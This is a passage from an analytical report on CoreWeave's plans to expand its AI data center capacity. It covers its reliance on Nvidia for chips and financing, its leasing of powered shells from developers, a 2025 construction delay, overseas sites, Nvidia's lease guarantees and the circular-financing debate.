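Nvidia could raise its prices. CoreWeave sets its rental prices to reach a target profit margin, so it can pass higher chip costs on to new customers while demand is strong. In August 2026, Intrator said that rental prices for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips were "setting new highs", Gerut reported. If rental demand weakened while Nvidia kept its prices high, CoreWeave would have to accept lower margins or buy fewer chips. It could not buy cheaper chips from another maker for customers whose contracts require Nvidia GPUs.

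Nvidia could also send scarce chips to CoreWeave's rivals, many of which it supplies. CoreWeave's purchases are less diversified than they look. The largest supplier's share fell from 57 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025, which *Primary documents* attributes to CoreWeave buying from a wider range of server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro. CoreWeave can switch server makers if one is late, but that won't help if Nvidia is short of GPUs.

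CoreWeave is coming to rely on Nvidia for money as well as chips. In November, Intrator said customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would supply most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). If Nvidia ran into trouble, CoreWeave could lose chips and financing at the same time.

Customers could also switch to other chips, which became easier during 2026. Google announced that it would sell TPUs directly to selected customers for their own data centers. In October it launched TorchTPU, which *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) describes as a challenge to Nvidia. A week later, Oracle announced that it would offer TPUs in 2027, the first rival cloud to do so, according to *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of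 compute'* (Hale, 2026). Oracle also rents out large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, so its decision shows that a cloud company can add TPUs without giving up Nvidia.

CoreWeave's take-or-pay contracts protect it for a while, but customers who come to prefer TPUs can switch when those contracts end or when they order more capacity. CoreWeave is therefore most exposed in the later part of the buildout, for which it needs to secure sites and power years before it knows which chips customers will want. TPUs also need land, buildings and electricity, so CoreWeave could still use many of those sites if demand shifted before it bought the computers.

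## How does CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings?

CoreWeave leases most of its data center space from developers, companies that find land, arrange an electricity supply and put up the building. It has also begun to build some sites itself and to secure land that already has access to electricity. In either case, CoreWeave can't install chips until the land, power and building are ready. In 2025 one developer fell behind, and CoreWeave had billions of dollars of equipment that it could not yet put into service.

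### From land to a working data center

A planned site near Mumbai shows how CoreWeave and a developer typically divide the job. CoreWeave will lease 240 MW from AdaniConneX, a joint venture between India's Adani Group and the American data center company EdgeConneX. Hart (2026) reported in *Liquid-Cooled AI Drives CoreWeave's 240MW India Push* that the capacity will fill three buildings at Taloja, in Navi Mumbai. News of the lease came out in early October 2026, and the first phase should open in mid-2028.

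At a site like this, the developer first buys a plot of land or takes an option on one, and applies for planning permission. It also asks the local utility for a grid connection, often before it has fully paid for the land, because a plot without one is of little use for a data center. The utility then studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. For a request of several hundred megawatts, it often finds that it must build more of them first.

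The developer and the utility next sign an agreement on how much power the site will get, when it will arrive and who pays for the new equipment. Many utilities now ask large customers for deposits or minimum monthly payments. Otherwise, households and other businesses could end up paying for a line to a data center that never opens.

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, and a substation has to lower the voltage before the building can use the power. The transformers that do this are a common source of delay because manufacturers build the large ones to order. In 2025, buyers often waited two years or more. A developer that waits for a tenant before ordering transformers may finish the building before it can get power.

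The developer's contractors also install the cooling, which has to suit the tenant's chips. The GPU halls at Taloja will use direct liquid cooling, in which pipes carry liquid to metal plates on the chips. Hart reported that each rack could draw more than 100 kW, which produces too much heat for air cooling to remove practically. The developer therefore needs to know roughly which chips CoreWeave will use well before the chips arrive. A hall designed for older, air-cooled racks would need an expensive refit to house Rubin chips.

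CoreWeave takes over when the building has power and cooling. It brings in the racks, connects them and tests the whole system, which takes one to two months on average. It sometimes starts before the entire building is ready. In February 2026, CoreWeave told investors that it had been installing servers at one delayed project in stages, within weeks of getting access to each part.

The customer then has to accept the computing capacity. CoreWeave earns nothing from a five-year contract until the machines work, and its revenue backlog depends on this last step because it counts committed revenue "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements".

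| Step | Who does it | Rough time | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Developer | Several months to over a year | Zoning, local objections |
| Grid study and utility agreement | Utility, at the developer's request | One year to more than five | Full lines, long queues of requests |
| Substation and transformers | Utility or developer | Often two years or more | Slow delivery of equipment |
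| Building and cooling | Developer's contractors | One to two years | Shortages of workers and electrical parts |
| Racks and testing | CoreWeave | One to two months | Late access, faulty parts |
| Customer acceptance | Customer and CoreWeave | Revenue typically starts by the third month | Failed tests |

The times for the first four steps are approximate ranges for large American sites in 2025 and 2026, and individual projects vary widely. The last two rows use CoreWeave's own figures.

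These steps overlap but can still easily take more than three years. CoreWeave usually has active power eighteen months to two years after signing a contract, because developers have often done much of the work by then. In June 2025, for example, the developer Applied Digital leased CoreWeave 250 MW at its campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, and expected to have the first 100 MW ready by the end of that year. This was possible because it had started the building long before CoreWeave became a tenant. That August, CoreWeave leased another 150 MW there, in a building Applied Digital was still planning, with opening expected in 2027.

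CoreWeave can therefore grow quickly while developers have half-finished sites to offer. If it and its rivals lease all of those sites, CoreWeave will have to sign leases earlier in a site's development and wait longer for power.

Some developers generate electricity on site to shorten the wait for grid power. This can help a data center open sooner, but the equipment needs its own fuel supply and permits. For example, Bloom Energy announced in July 2024 that it would supply fuel cells for CoreWeave at a data center in Volo, Illinois, owned by Chirisa Technology Parks. The fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom planned to have them working in the third quarter of 2025.

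### Leasing from developers

Leasing lets CoreWeave take on many sites at once without buying land or managing construction at each one. The developer raises the money for the building, so CoreWeave can spend its own on chips. In return, CoreWeave commits to years of rent. In November 2025, it had $34 billion of scheduled payments on leases starting between then and 2028 (Gerut, 2025, *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*).

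When new capacity enters service, CoreWeave begins to record lease, electricity and equipment depreciation costs, while customer revenue builds up over the following months. This is one reason its profit margins fall when it opens a lot of space at once.

Several of CoreWeave's landlords began as Bitcoin miners or built sites for them. Mining uses large numbers of computers to compete for newly issued Bitcoin, so these companies already had land with strong grid connections when demand for AI computing surged. This lets them skip part of the wait for electricity, but they still have to rebuild much of a site because AI racks need better cooling, more reliable power and much faster networks.

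Galaxy, a digital-asset company, owns one such site, the Helios campus in West Texas. Galaxy had approval to draw 800 MW from the grid, and during 2025 CoreWeave committed in three stages to lease all of that capacity. Galaxy expected the 800 MW to support about 526 MW of computers, with the rest going to cooling, other equipment and spare capacity.

Because of the gap between those two numbers, it matters whether CoreWeave's own totals cover whole sites or only computers. According to w.media's *CoreWeave debuts in Indonesia with 360MW across three data centers* (2026), CoreWeave described its capacity there as 360 MW of "contracted IT power". That term means the supply to the computers alone. This suggests that CoreWeave's totals may cover only computers, but one deal doesn't establish how it counts power at its other sites.

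CoreWeave tries not to depend too heavily on any one landlord. In November 2025, Intrator told investors that no provider accounted for more than about 20 percent of the company's contracted power, according to FactSet's transcript, *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). CoreWeave had 2.9 GW under contract at the time, so 20 percent was about 580 MW. It was leasing about 590 MW from Core Scientific, another Bitcoin miner that had moved into AI, so Core Scientific was probably its largest landlord.

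### The failed purchase of Core Scientific

CoreWeave had tried to buy that landlord, Core Scientific. In July 2025 the two companies agreed to an all-stock deal then worth about $9 billion. The merger would have given CoreWeave all of Core Scientific's land and power, including the sites it was renting, and ended its rent payments on those sites.

Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October. Intrator said they wanted a higher price than CoreWeave thought appropriate. He added that the outcome would "in no way" harm CoreWeave's growth plans.

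CoreWeave's later growth largely supports its chief executive's statement, though a chief executive would be likely to say this after losing a deal. The company kept its 590 MW of leases, and its total contracted power rose from 2.9 GW to more than 4.6 GW over the following year. The merger would have changed who controlled those 590 MW without adding to them. It would have helped the buildout mainly by bringing in Core Scientific's unused power and experience in developing sites, which CoreWeave has since had to build up for itself.

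Ownership would also have given CoreWeave more say over schedules and contractors. It could have moved workers between sites, for example, or paid extra to speed up a building that a customer needed urgently. But it would still have waited in the same queues for transformers and grid connections.

### Building its own sites

CoreWeave's own projects include sites in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and Kenilworth, New Jersey. The Lancaster site is to start with 100 MW and could expand to 300 MW. CoreWeave intends to commit up to $6 billion to equip it, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave Reports Record Q3 Results* (2025).

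Intrator presents these projects as a way to reduce the risk of delays. On the November 2025 call, he said building its own sites put CoreWeave closer to the physical infrastructure and gave it firsthand information about suppliers. A company that orders its own transformers can learn of a late delivery sooner than a tenant who relies on a landlord to report it, and can use what it learns to judge whether its landlords' schedules are realistic.

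CoreWeave has set up a dedicated organization for this work, and its staff also help outside developers finish their buildings. That help may matter more in the near term than the company's own projects, which are small compared with its target. Even at its full 300 MW, Lancaster would supply less than 4 percent of 8 GW.

CoreWeave has good reasons to start slowly. Each site it builds ties up money long before any customer pays, and CoreWeave bears the cost of mistakes that a landlord would otherwise share. Intrator said the company would keep leasing because it needs outside developers to grow at its current speed and scale.

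### Securing land with power

CoreWeave can also take control of powered land, which already has a grid connection or a firm right to one. This gives it a head start on getting power, the slowest part of the process, and it can then build there itself or bring in a developer. Powered land is riskier than a finished building, however, because the utility may deliver the power late while CoreWeave keeps paying for the land.

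Powered land is the least developed of CoreWeave's routes, based on public information. The Energy Mag reported that the company increased its "powered land footprint" in the second quarter of 2026. The "further potential power" that CoreWeave announced that August includes such land, but the company gave no separate figure for it.

An expansion option offers a similar benefit at lower cost, because CoreWeave can reserve space without committing to all of it. At Taloja, CoreWeave has the right to double its 240 MW, according to *CoreWeave携手AdaniConneX，将在印度建立其首批数据中心*, Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. This lets CoreWeave grow there without looking for another site if demand is strong when the first buildings open, or let the option go if demand is weak.

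Nvidia's credit can make any of these deals easier for CoreWeave to sign. In February 2026, CoreWeave said it would use that help selectively as it looked for more land, power and building shells.

### The 2025 delay

CoreWeave depends on outside developers, and on 10 November 2025 it announced that one of them would hand over powered shells late. The delay affected a large block of computing for one customer, and CoreWeave lowered its forecasts for the year.

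The biggest change was to capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. CoreWeave cut its 2025 forecast from between $20 billion and $23 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion, a drop of about 40 percent at the midpoint. It cut its revenue forecast much less, from between $5.15 billion and $5.35 billion to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion. Gerut reported that CoreWeave's stock fell 6 percent in after-hours trading.

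The 40 percent figure makes the delay look worse than it was. CoreWeave counts equipment in its capital expenditure only once it enters service, and lists it separately as construction in progress until then. If a building is late, the year's capital expenditure excludes the servers meant for it, even though CoreWeave has already bought them.

Agrawal told analysts to expect most of the reduction to reappear as construction in progress. That balance had already grown by $2.8 billion in three months, to $6.9 billion, as equipment accumulated. CoreWeave had chips and servers but nowhere yet to install them; it had not canceled 40 percent of its purchases. The delay is costly because the equipment earns nothing while it sits idle, and newer models are on the way.

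The customer also kept the contract. It accepted a later start and moved the end date back to match, so CoreWeave retained the full value of the deal. This reflected how hard it was to find the same computing elsewhere in late 2025. A customer with more alternatives might have asked for a discount or left.

CoreWeave did not identify the developer on the call. When JPMorgan's Mark Murphy asked whether it was Core Scientific, Intrator declined to discuss any individual provider. The number of delayed sites was also unclear. Gerut wrote of delays at "some of CoreWeave's data centers", while Intrator at one point described a problem at a single data center. Agrawal confirmed that all of the cut came from one provider.

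Intrator expected CoreWeave to make up most of the lost time by the end of March 2026. In February, the company announced that it had cleared the delays sooner than expected and had delivered more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips, the generation used in GB200 systems, to the affected customer. CoreWeave did not say what share of the customer's order this was, so the claim that the delays were resolved relies partly on the company's word.

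CoreWeave's capital expenditure for 2025 was $14.9 billion, above the reduced forecast, because the company put $8.2 billion of equipment into service in the last three months of the year. Revenue was $5.1 billion, within the lowered range. Morgan Stanley's Josh Baer asked why the faster deliveries had not raised revenue or active power further. Agrawal replied that much of the capacity had come online near the end of the quarter, too late to earn much in 2025.

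### What the delay suggests about the bottleneck

On the November call, Murphy asked whether the industry was short of power or workers. Intrator answered that there was "plenty of power right now" and enough for the next couple of years, but that powered shells were in short supply. He meant that electricity was available from the grid, but developers could not finish buildings and connect them to it fast enough.

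A year later, Global Data Center Hub (2026) still called power the bottleneck in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. The two views overlap, because a site without a working substation lacks usable power even if the region has plenty. The difference matters more later in the decade, because Intrator's assurance covered only the next two years or so and CoreWeave will need many of its remaining sites after that. More builders and parts would solve a shortage of shells, but a region short of electricity needs new power plants and lines, which take longer.

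CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2026 also suggest that chip supply was not holding it back. It received equipment earlier than planned, and its capital expenditure reached $14.5 billion, above its forecast of $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion. Yet it left its year-end forecast for active power unchanged at more than 1.85 GW.

Intrator's main answer to the risk of more delays is that they will do less harm as CoreWeave grows. When the company had 590 MW running, a late block of 200 or 300 MW could disrupt a whole quarter. In a portfolio of several gigawatts, he argued, a 100 MW site that opens a week or two late would barely matter.

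Leasing from many landlords works well against isolated problems, such as a contractor's mistake or a flooded building site, but less well against shortages that affect everyone. Intrator called the delays "systemic", and developers compete for many of the same transformers, switchgear and electricians. If these run short, several of CoreWeave's landlords could fall behind together. Newer sites are also bigger, so a single late campus could hold up several hundred megawatts.

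### Expanding outside the United States

More than 1.3 GW of CoreWeave's contracted power was outside the United States by the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. That was about 28 percent of the 4.6 GW total. CoreWeave has not disclosed how much of this overseas capacity is running. Based on the opening dates of its largest projects, it can't be much more than half and is probably far less.

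Indonesia and India together account for 600 MW, nearly half of the overseas total, and no capacity in either country is due to open before 2028. In Indonesia, CoreWeave will own and operate the computing equipment at three sites. The company had no data centers in the Asia-Pacific region before these deals. It says that businesses and governments in Asia increasingly want AI computing close to their data and users.

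The sites known to be running are much smaller. In May 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a 15 MW site in Barcelona with MERLIN Edged, designed for 10,224 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The mayor inaugurated the building the same day. According to Baxtel's *CoreWeave*, a page that tracks CoreWeave's sites, the company brought most of a planned 22.5 MW online in October 2026 at a Copenhagen data center that the Nordic company atNorth owns and operates.

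| Location | Partner | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, three sites | – | 360 MW | Due in 2028 |
| Navi Mumbai, India | AdaniConneX | 240 MW, with a right to double it | First phase due in mid-2028 |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | atNorth | 22.5 MW | Mostly running by late October 2026 |
| Barcelona, Spain | MERLIN Edged | 15 MW | Opened in May 2025 |

CoreWeave's agreement with the Swedish operator Conapto for two sites in Stockholm brought its European total to eight, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Expands Swedish Presence with Conapto Data Center Deal*. The Stockholm sites will send some of their waste heat to the city's district heating system, which warms buildings with piped hot water. In Britain, CoreWeave has committed £2.5 billion in total, and its plans there include a large site in Scotland.

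Spain could also become much more important to CoreWeave than the Barcelona site suggests. The property company Merlin plans to develop 274 MW in Madrid, Bilbao, Barcelona and Lisbon in partnership with CoreWeave, according to Freshfields' *Inside infrastructure spotlight on Spain's data centre assets*. Merlin expects to spend €2.4 billion on the project over four years. Some of the capacity is in Portugal and some may go to other tenants, so not all of the 274 MW should be counted as CoreWeave's capacity in Spain.

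Spreading sites across countries gives CoreWeave access to more grids and developers, and makes it less vulnerable to a shortage or a new law in any one place. But it has little experience in its largest new markets. Global Data Center Hub argues that in India and Indonesia, getting the grid connection, transmission lines and permits on time is usually harder than signing a power deal. CoreWeave doesn't control any of these, though its local partners should know the system better. The 2028 opening dates leave some room for delay, but a site that opened two years late would miss the deadline if "by 2030" means the start of that year.

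## What does Nvidia contribute beyond its $2 billion?

Nvidia can also guarantee CoreWeave's rent, promising a landlord that it will pay if CoreWeave can't. It has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to others, under a contract valued at $6.3 billion. Nvidia reports its guarantees for neoclouds as a combined total, so its figures don't show how much of the 5 GW it has helped CoreWeave secure.

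### How a stronger company's credit secures a site

A developer usually borrows most of the cost of a data center and repays the loan from the rent. A lender that doubts CoreWeave will still be paying rent in ten or fifteen years may charge a high interest rate, offer a smaller loan or refuse to lend.

To reassure landlords, CoreWeave itself provides letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if CoreWeave doesn't. These mainly back its leases, and some run until 2041, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts. But the bank carries the risk that CoreWeave will fail, so it will issue only a limited amount.

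Nvidia can take on the same risk in two ways. It can guarantee the lease and pay the rent only if CoreWeave defaults, or it can sign the lease itself and transfer it to CoreWeave later. In both cases the lender can rely on Nvidia to pay. Nvidia borrowed for twenty years at about 5.6 percent in June 2026.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a 100 MW building, borrowing $800 million of it over 15 years. It wants a 15 percent yearly return on the other $200 million. The lender charges 9 percent if only CoreWeave promises to pay the rent, and 6 percent if Nvidia guarantees the rent for the full 15 years. These figures are round assumptions and do not come from an actual CoreWeave lease.

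| | Without a guarantee | With Nvidia's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 9% | 6% |
| Yearly loan payment | $99 million | $82 million |
| Developer's yearly return | $30 million | $30 million |
| Yearly rent needed | $129 million | $112 million |

If the developer passes on the whole saving, the rent falls by $17 million a year, or 13 percent. But the developer might keep some of the saving, and Nvidia would want something in return for taking the risk.

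The lower rent is probably the smaller benefit. CoreWeave earns roughly $10 billion a year from each gigawatt of active power, so a 100 MW site brings in more than $80 million a month. If Nvidia's guarantee led a lender to release the money one month sooner, the extra month of revenue would be worth about five times the yearly saving in rent, before costs. A guarantee can also determine which company gets a site when several want it.

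On CoreWeave's February 2026 earnings call, Evercore analyst Amit Daryanani asked whether Nvidia's credit support would measurably reduce the company's borrowing costs that year. Intrator replied that an investment-grade partner, one that rating agencies consider unlikely to default, lowers the cost of a data center. He said CoreWeave worked with Nvidia in this way "selectively, but certainly not exclusively". His use of the present tense suggests that Nvidia was already backing some of CoreWeave's sites, but he named none and gave no figure for the savings.

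He also argued that landlords want CoreWeave as a tenant anyway, because they like a mix of tenants and want a share in the growth of AI. CoreWeave's record partly supports this, since it contracted for close to 2 GW in 2025, before the January announcement. But some of those landlords may already have had a guarantee from Nvidia, so the record doesn't prove that CoreWeave could do the same alone.

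### What Nvidia has disclosed about its guarantees

Nvidia (2026) reported in its filing for the quarter to 26 April that it had guaranteed partners' data center leases during its 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 25 January. Its maximum exposure was $3.5 billion, which shrinks as the partners pay rent over five to seven years. These guarantees are therefore much shorter than the one in the example above.

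The partners paid for this help by giving Nvidia warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and by putting $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party. That is about a fifth of the amount Nvidia guaranteed. Tying up the cash is costly for a company in CoreWeave's position, which could otherwise spend it on chips.

Nvidia did not name the partners, but CoreWeave may be one of them. The total was $3,530 million on 25 January, the day before the announcement, and $3,529 million on 26 July, according to Nvidia's next quarterly filing (2026). Nvidia therefore probably gave few or no new lease guarantees to CoreWeave or any other neocloud in those six months, although new guarantees could in theory have replaced expiring ones almost exactly.

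The total has since risen sharply, mostly because of one deal. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments on leases for OpenAI at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The developer, SB Energy, is to build about 4.25 GW of computing capacity there in nine phases, each with a 20-year lease. Each guarantee generally starts when its lease does, and the first phase should be ready in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

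Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees had reached $118 billion by 25 October, up $9.5 billion in a quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). OpenAI accounts for $105 billion of that, leaving about $13 billion for everyone else. CoreWeave signed contracts for about 900 MW in roughly the same months, so some of the increase could be for its sites, but it could just as easily be for other companies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) links to an earlier report that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit backing for a data center that the neocloud Nscale planned for Anthropic.

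The OpenAI deal allows a rough estimate of the guarantees needed to cover all of CoreWeave's 5 GW. Nvidia's $105 billion limit works out at about $25 billion per gigawatt, or $1.2 million per megawatt for each year of the lease. On those terms, 5 GW would need about $124 billion of guarantees, or about $37 billion if they lasted only six years. Even the smaller figure is nearly three times the $13 billion that Nvidia had outstanding for all its partners except OpenAI, so Nvidia can't have guaranteed most of the 5 GW on terms like these. This is unsurprising, because CoreWeave had so far contracted for only about 1.5 GW of the new capacity.

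Nvidia has also signed leases that it doesn't intend to keep. By July it had committed $20 billion to data center leases that run for about 15 years and start in its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years. Kress, then finance chief, said Nvidia expected to "reassign these leases to third parties", as quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* (2026). At the rent in the example above, $20 billion would cover a little over 1 GW for 15 years. Nvidia has not named the companies that will take over the leases. The start dates would suit CoreWeave, but also most other neoclouds.

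Signing a lease itself exposes Nvidia to more risk than guaranteeing a tenant's lease. A guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults, but Nvidia owes rent on its own lease from the first day if nobody takes it over. However, by signing, Nvidia can secure a site before a neocloud has arranged its own financing.

### The $6.3 billion capacity agreement

Under CoreWeave's other large arrangement with Nvidia, which runs through 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's own customers don't use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). CoreWeave disclosed the arrangement in September 2025, four months before the 5 GW announcement. The two companies had first announced it in April 2023.

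Nvidia gets computing time under this agreement, not shares, so some press reports are wrong to call it a $6.3 billion investment. Nvidia pays only for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. In August 2026 Intrator described CoreWeave's near-term capacity as "effectively sold out", so Nvidia has probably had to buy little so far.

The agreement is useful to CoreWeave even if Nvidia never pays much under it, because lenders know that Nvidia would rent some of the machines if a customer left. Nvidia, however, said it made the agreement to guarantee itself computing capacity when needed, since demand was growing and large data centers took a long time to build.

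The protection is small compared with the buildout. At about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, $6.3 billion would pay for a little under 100 MW from late 2025 until 2032, or about 2 percent of 5 GW. The contract could still matter a lot to the lender on a particular site, but it would not be enough to sustain CoreWeave through a general fall in demand for AI computing.

Nvidia has since made larger agreements of a similar kind. By July 2026 it had committed $36 billion to what it calls AI cloud agreements. Under these, a neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia agrees to rent the computing capacity. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. If the sales meet certain conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of the revenue. Nvidia has not said whether the $36 billion includes the CoreWeave contract, but the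 total is nearly six times the size of that contract, so most of it must be for other companies.

### The $500 billion financing plan

On 10 August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield. Gerut reported the plan in an article on CoreWeave's results, which came out the next day. The plan relies on money from outside investors, and Nvidia did not promise to supply the $500 billion itself.

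Goldman Sachs and the investment firm KKR had joined the financing by the time Nvidia published its quarterly results later that month. The financing still depended on final, binding contracts. Nvidia did not say in its results release whether CoreWeave could draw on the money.

CoreWeave would be an obvious candidate because it is one of Nvidia's best-known customers and needs a lot of capital. A tenth of the $500 billion would exceed the $30 billion to $35 billion in capital expenditure that CoreWeave forecast in February for all of 2026. But the investment firms would be committing their clients' money and would judge CoreWeave for themselves. They could turn it down, or lend at a rate that made a new site unprofitable.

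Intrator may have had this plan in mind when, as Wheatley reported, he told analysts that hardware partners such as Nvidia would help supply CoreWeave's capital for 2027. He may also have meant help such as extra time to pay for equipment. Nvidia sometimes gives customers 90 days to a year to pay, but in its July filing it mentioned this only for investment-grade customers. CoreWeave told investors in February that it was still working toward an investment-grade rating.

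Nvidia also puts some of its own money into this kind of financing. Its investments in infrastructure financiers, the funds and companies that pay for data centers, grew from $1.0 billion in April to $3.3 billion in July. If those financiers lend to a neocloud that buys Nvidia's chips, some of the money has come indirectly from Nvidia.

| Form of support | Nvidia's total for all partners | What is public about CoreWeave |
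|---|---|---|
| Lease guarantees | About $13 billion in October, plus up to $105 billion for OpenAI | Intrator says CoreWeave uses Nvidia's credit selectively; no amount |
| Leases Nvidia expects to hand over | $20 billion in July | Nvidia has not named the future tenants |
| Agreements to rent neoclouds' capacity | $36 billion in July | A contract valued at $6.3 billion, which may or may not be in the total |
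| Financing from outside investors | $500 billion planned | Nvidia did not address CoreWeave's access in its August results |

### Is Nvidia funding purchases of its own chips?

Some of Nvidia's $2 billion can return to Nvidia, because CoreWeave can spend it on servers full of Nvidia's GPUs. The companies that assemble the servers keep part of the money, but they have to pay Nvidia for the chips.

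Critics' objections are easiest to understand in the extreme case where CoreWeave spends the whole $2 billion on Nvidia's products. Nvidia would get all its cash back as revenue and still own the shares. At the gross margin of about 75 percent that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October, the equipment would cost roughly $500 million to produce, leaving a gross profit of about $1.5 billion. That profit would exceed the roughly $700 million in value that the shares had lost by mid-November.

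That calculation overstates the benefit, because CoreWeave already had customers waiting for the chips and would have bought many of them without the investment. Nvidia gains from the loop only to the extent that its money leads to purchases CoreWeave would not otherwise have made.

CoreWeave also pays Nvidia much more than Nvidia has invested in it. If half of CoreWeave's planned 2026 spending reached Nvidia, that would be $15 billion to $17.5 billion, about eight times Nvidia's January investment. Lenders, customers and other shareholders have to supply the difference. The full 5 GW would cost CoreWeave well over $150 billion at the cost per gigawatt implied by its 2026 plans, and Nvidia's $2 billion would cover about 1 percent of that.

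The objection is stronger when applied to everything Nvidia finances. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, from late January to late July 2026, Nvidia added a net $31 billion to its stakes in private companies, equal to about 17 percent of its revenue in that period. That sum is too large to dismiss, although 17 percent is not an estimate of circular sales, because not all of those companies buy many Nvidia chips.

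Guarantees can also produce sales without any cash leaving Nvidia. The clearest example is SB Energy's Ohio campus, which must use Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions, in exchange for the guarantee. Nvidia has published no such condition for CoreWeave's sites, but CoreWeave rents out only Nvidia GPUs anyway. According to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, Nvidia secures customers and power for its chips but takes on more risk that its partners won't be able to pay.

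Nvidia has answered the criticism partly with an August forecast of 70 percent revenue growth for its next fiscal year. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) presented the forecast as a response to people worried about a bubble and circular financing. But it doesn't answer the objection to circular financing, because revenue growth includes sales that Nvidia helped to finance.

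Kress gave a more relevant reply in November, when she said that Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Other parties must therefore commit money before Nvidia is at risk. She has also estimated that the leading AI labs will provide about 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reported. If that figure includes the chips the labs rent through neoclouds, it limits how much of Nvidia's growth can depend on labs it has financed, but it is much weaker evidence of such a limit if it covers only direct purchases.

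CoreWeave answers that customers order the computing before it builds. "We are not building towards this trajectory speculatively," Agrawal told investors in February. He said that substantially all of the company's 2026 capital expenditure was for contracts customers had already signed. Intrator made the same point when an analyst asked about profit margins.

The strength of this answer depends on the customer. Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest in 2025, can pay from its own profitable businesses, so the money it spends renting Nvidia GPUs from CoreWeave comes from outside the loop. The answer is weaker for OpenAI. Nvidia is backing OpenAI's Ohio leases, so a problem at OpenAI could hurt Nvidia as a guarantor and also cut the income CoreWeave uses to pay for chips.

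On balance, the charge of circular financing is a weak description of CoreWeave's growth so far. Nvidia's cash covers a small part of CoreWeave's spending, and CoreWeave's largest customer can pay without Nvidia's help. The charge could become stronger if CoreWeave relies on Nvidia for much of its capital in 2027 or fills its new sites with customers that Nvidia also supports.

### What would happen to Nvidia if CoreWeave failed

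Nvidia could easily absorb direct losses on its CoreWeave stake. In January it reported holding 47.2 million shares. If it still holds them all, its stake was worth about $2.7 billion at the mid-November price. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, so losing the whole stake would cost it less than four days of profit.

Lease guarantees could cost Nvidia more, but EconoTimes reported that it had made no payments on any by 25 October. Even if all of the roughly $13 billion in guarantees that isn't for OpenAI were for CoreWeave, which is very unlikely, the full amount would be about a fifth of Nvidia's profit for one quarter. Nvidia would pay it over several years, and the escrow and any new tenant would reduce it.

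Losing CoreWeave as a customer would hurt Nvidia more. CoreWeave's capital expenditure was $14.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had gone to Nvidia, it would have made up about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its closest fiscal quarter. The real share is lower because CoreWeave also buys equipment from other suppliers. Microsoft and CoreWeave's other customers would still need computing, so they would probably order some of the same chips through another cloud company or buy them directly.

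However, CoreWeave's lenders might seize its GPUs and sell them. Its balance sheet listed $46.7 billion of property and equipment in mid-2026, mostly GPUs. Selling that many at once could push down the price of used chips. Other neoclouds borrow against similar chips, so their lenders might demand higher interest or stop lending, and those companies would then buy less from Nvidia. Nvidia might help CoreWeave or find a buyer for it just to avoid this, though it has not publicly promised to.

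The worst case for Nvidia is a general fall in demand that ruins several neoclouds at once. Nvidia could then have to pay the rent on sites it guaranteed, keep leases it meant to hand over and rent computing that nobody else wanted. The published limits for these three commitments total about $69 billion without OpenAI, a little more than Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter. OpenAI's leases could add as much as $105 billion in later years, once the buildings are ready. Nvidia would owe these sums over many years, but its profits would be falling too, because the companies it had guaranteed would no longer be buying its chips.

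## What would the buildout cost, and who has agreed to buy the computing?

At its 2026 rate of spending, CoreWeave would need about $120 billion more to reach 5 GW of active power and about $235 billion more to reach 8 GW. These figures exclude most of the buildings, which developers would pay for. By the end of September 2026, CoreWeave's customers had signed contracts worth $132.5 billion, probably enough to use about a third of 8 GW for five years.

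### What CoreWeave spends on each gigawatt

CoreWeave expects capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, as Dina reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). It should add about 1 GW of active power over the year, so each gigawatt costs roughly $38 billion. At that rate, the 3.15 GW it needs after 2026 to reach 5 GW would cost about $120 billion, and the 6.15 GW it needs to reach 8 GW would cost about $235 billion.

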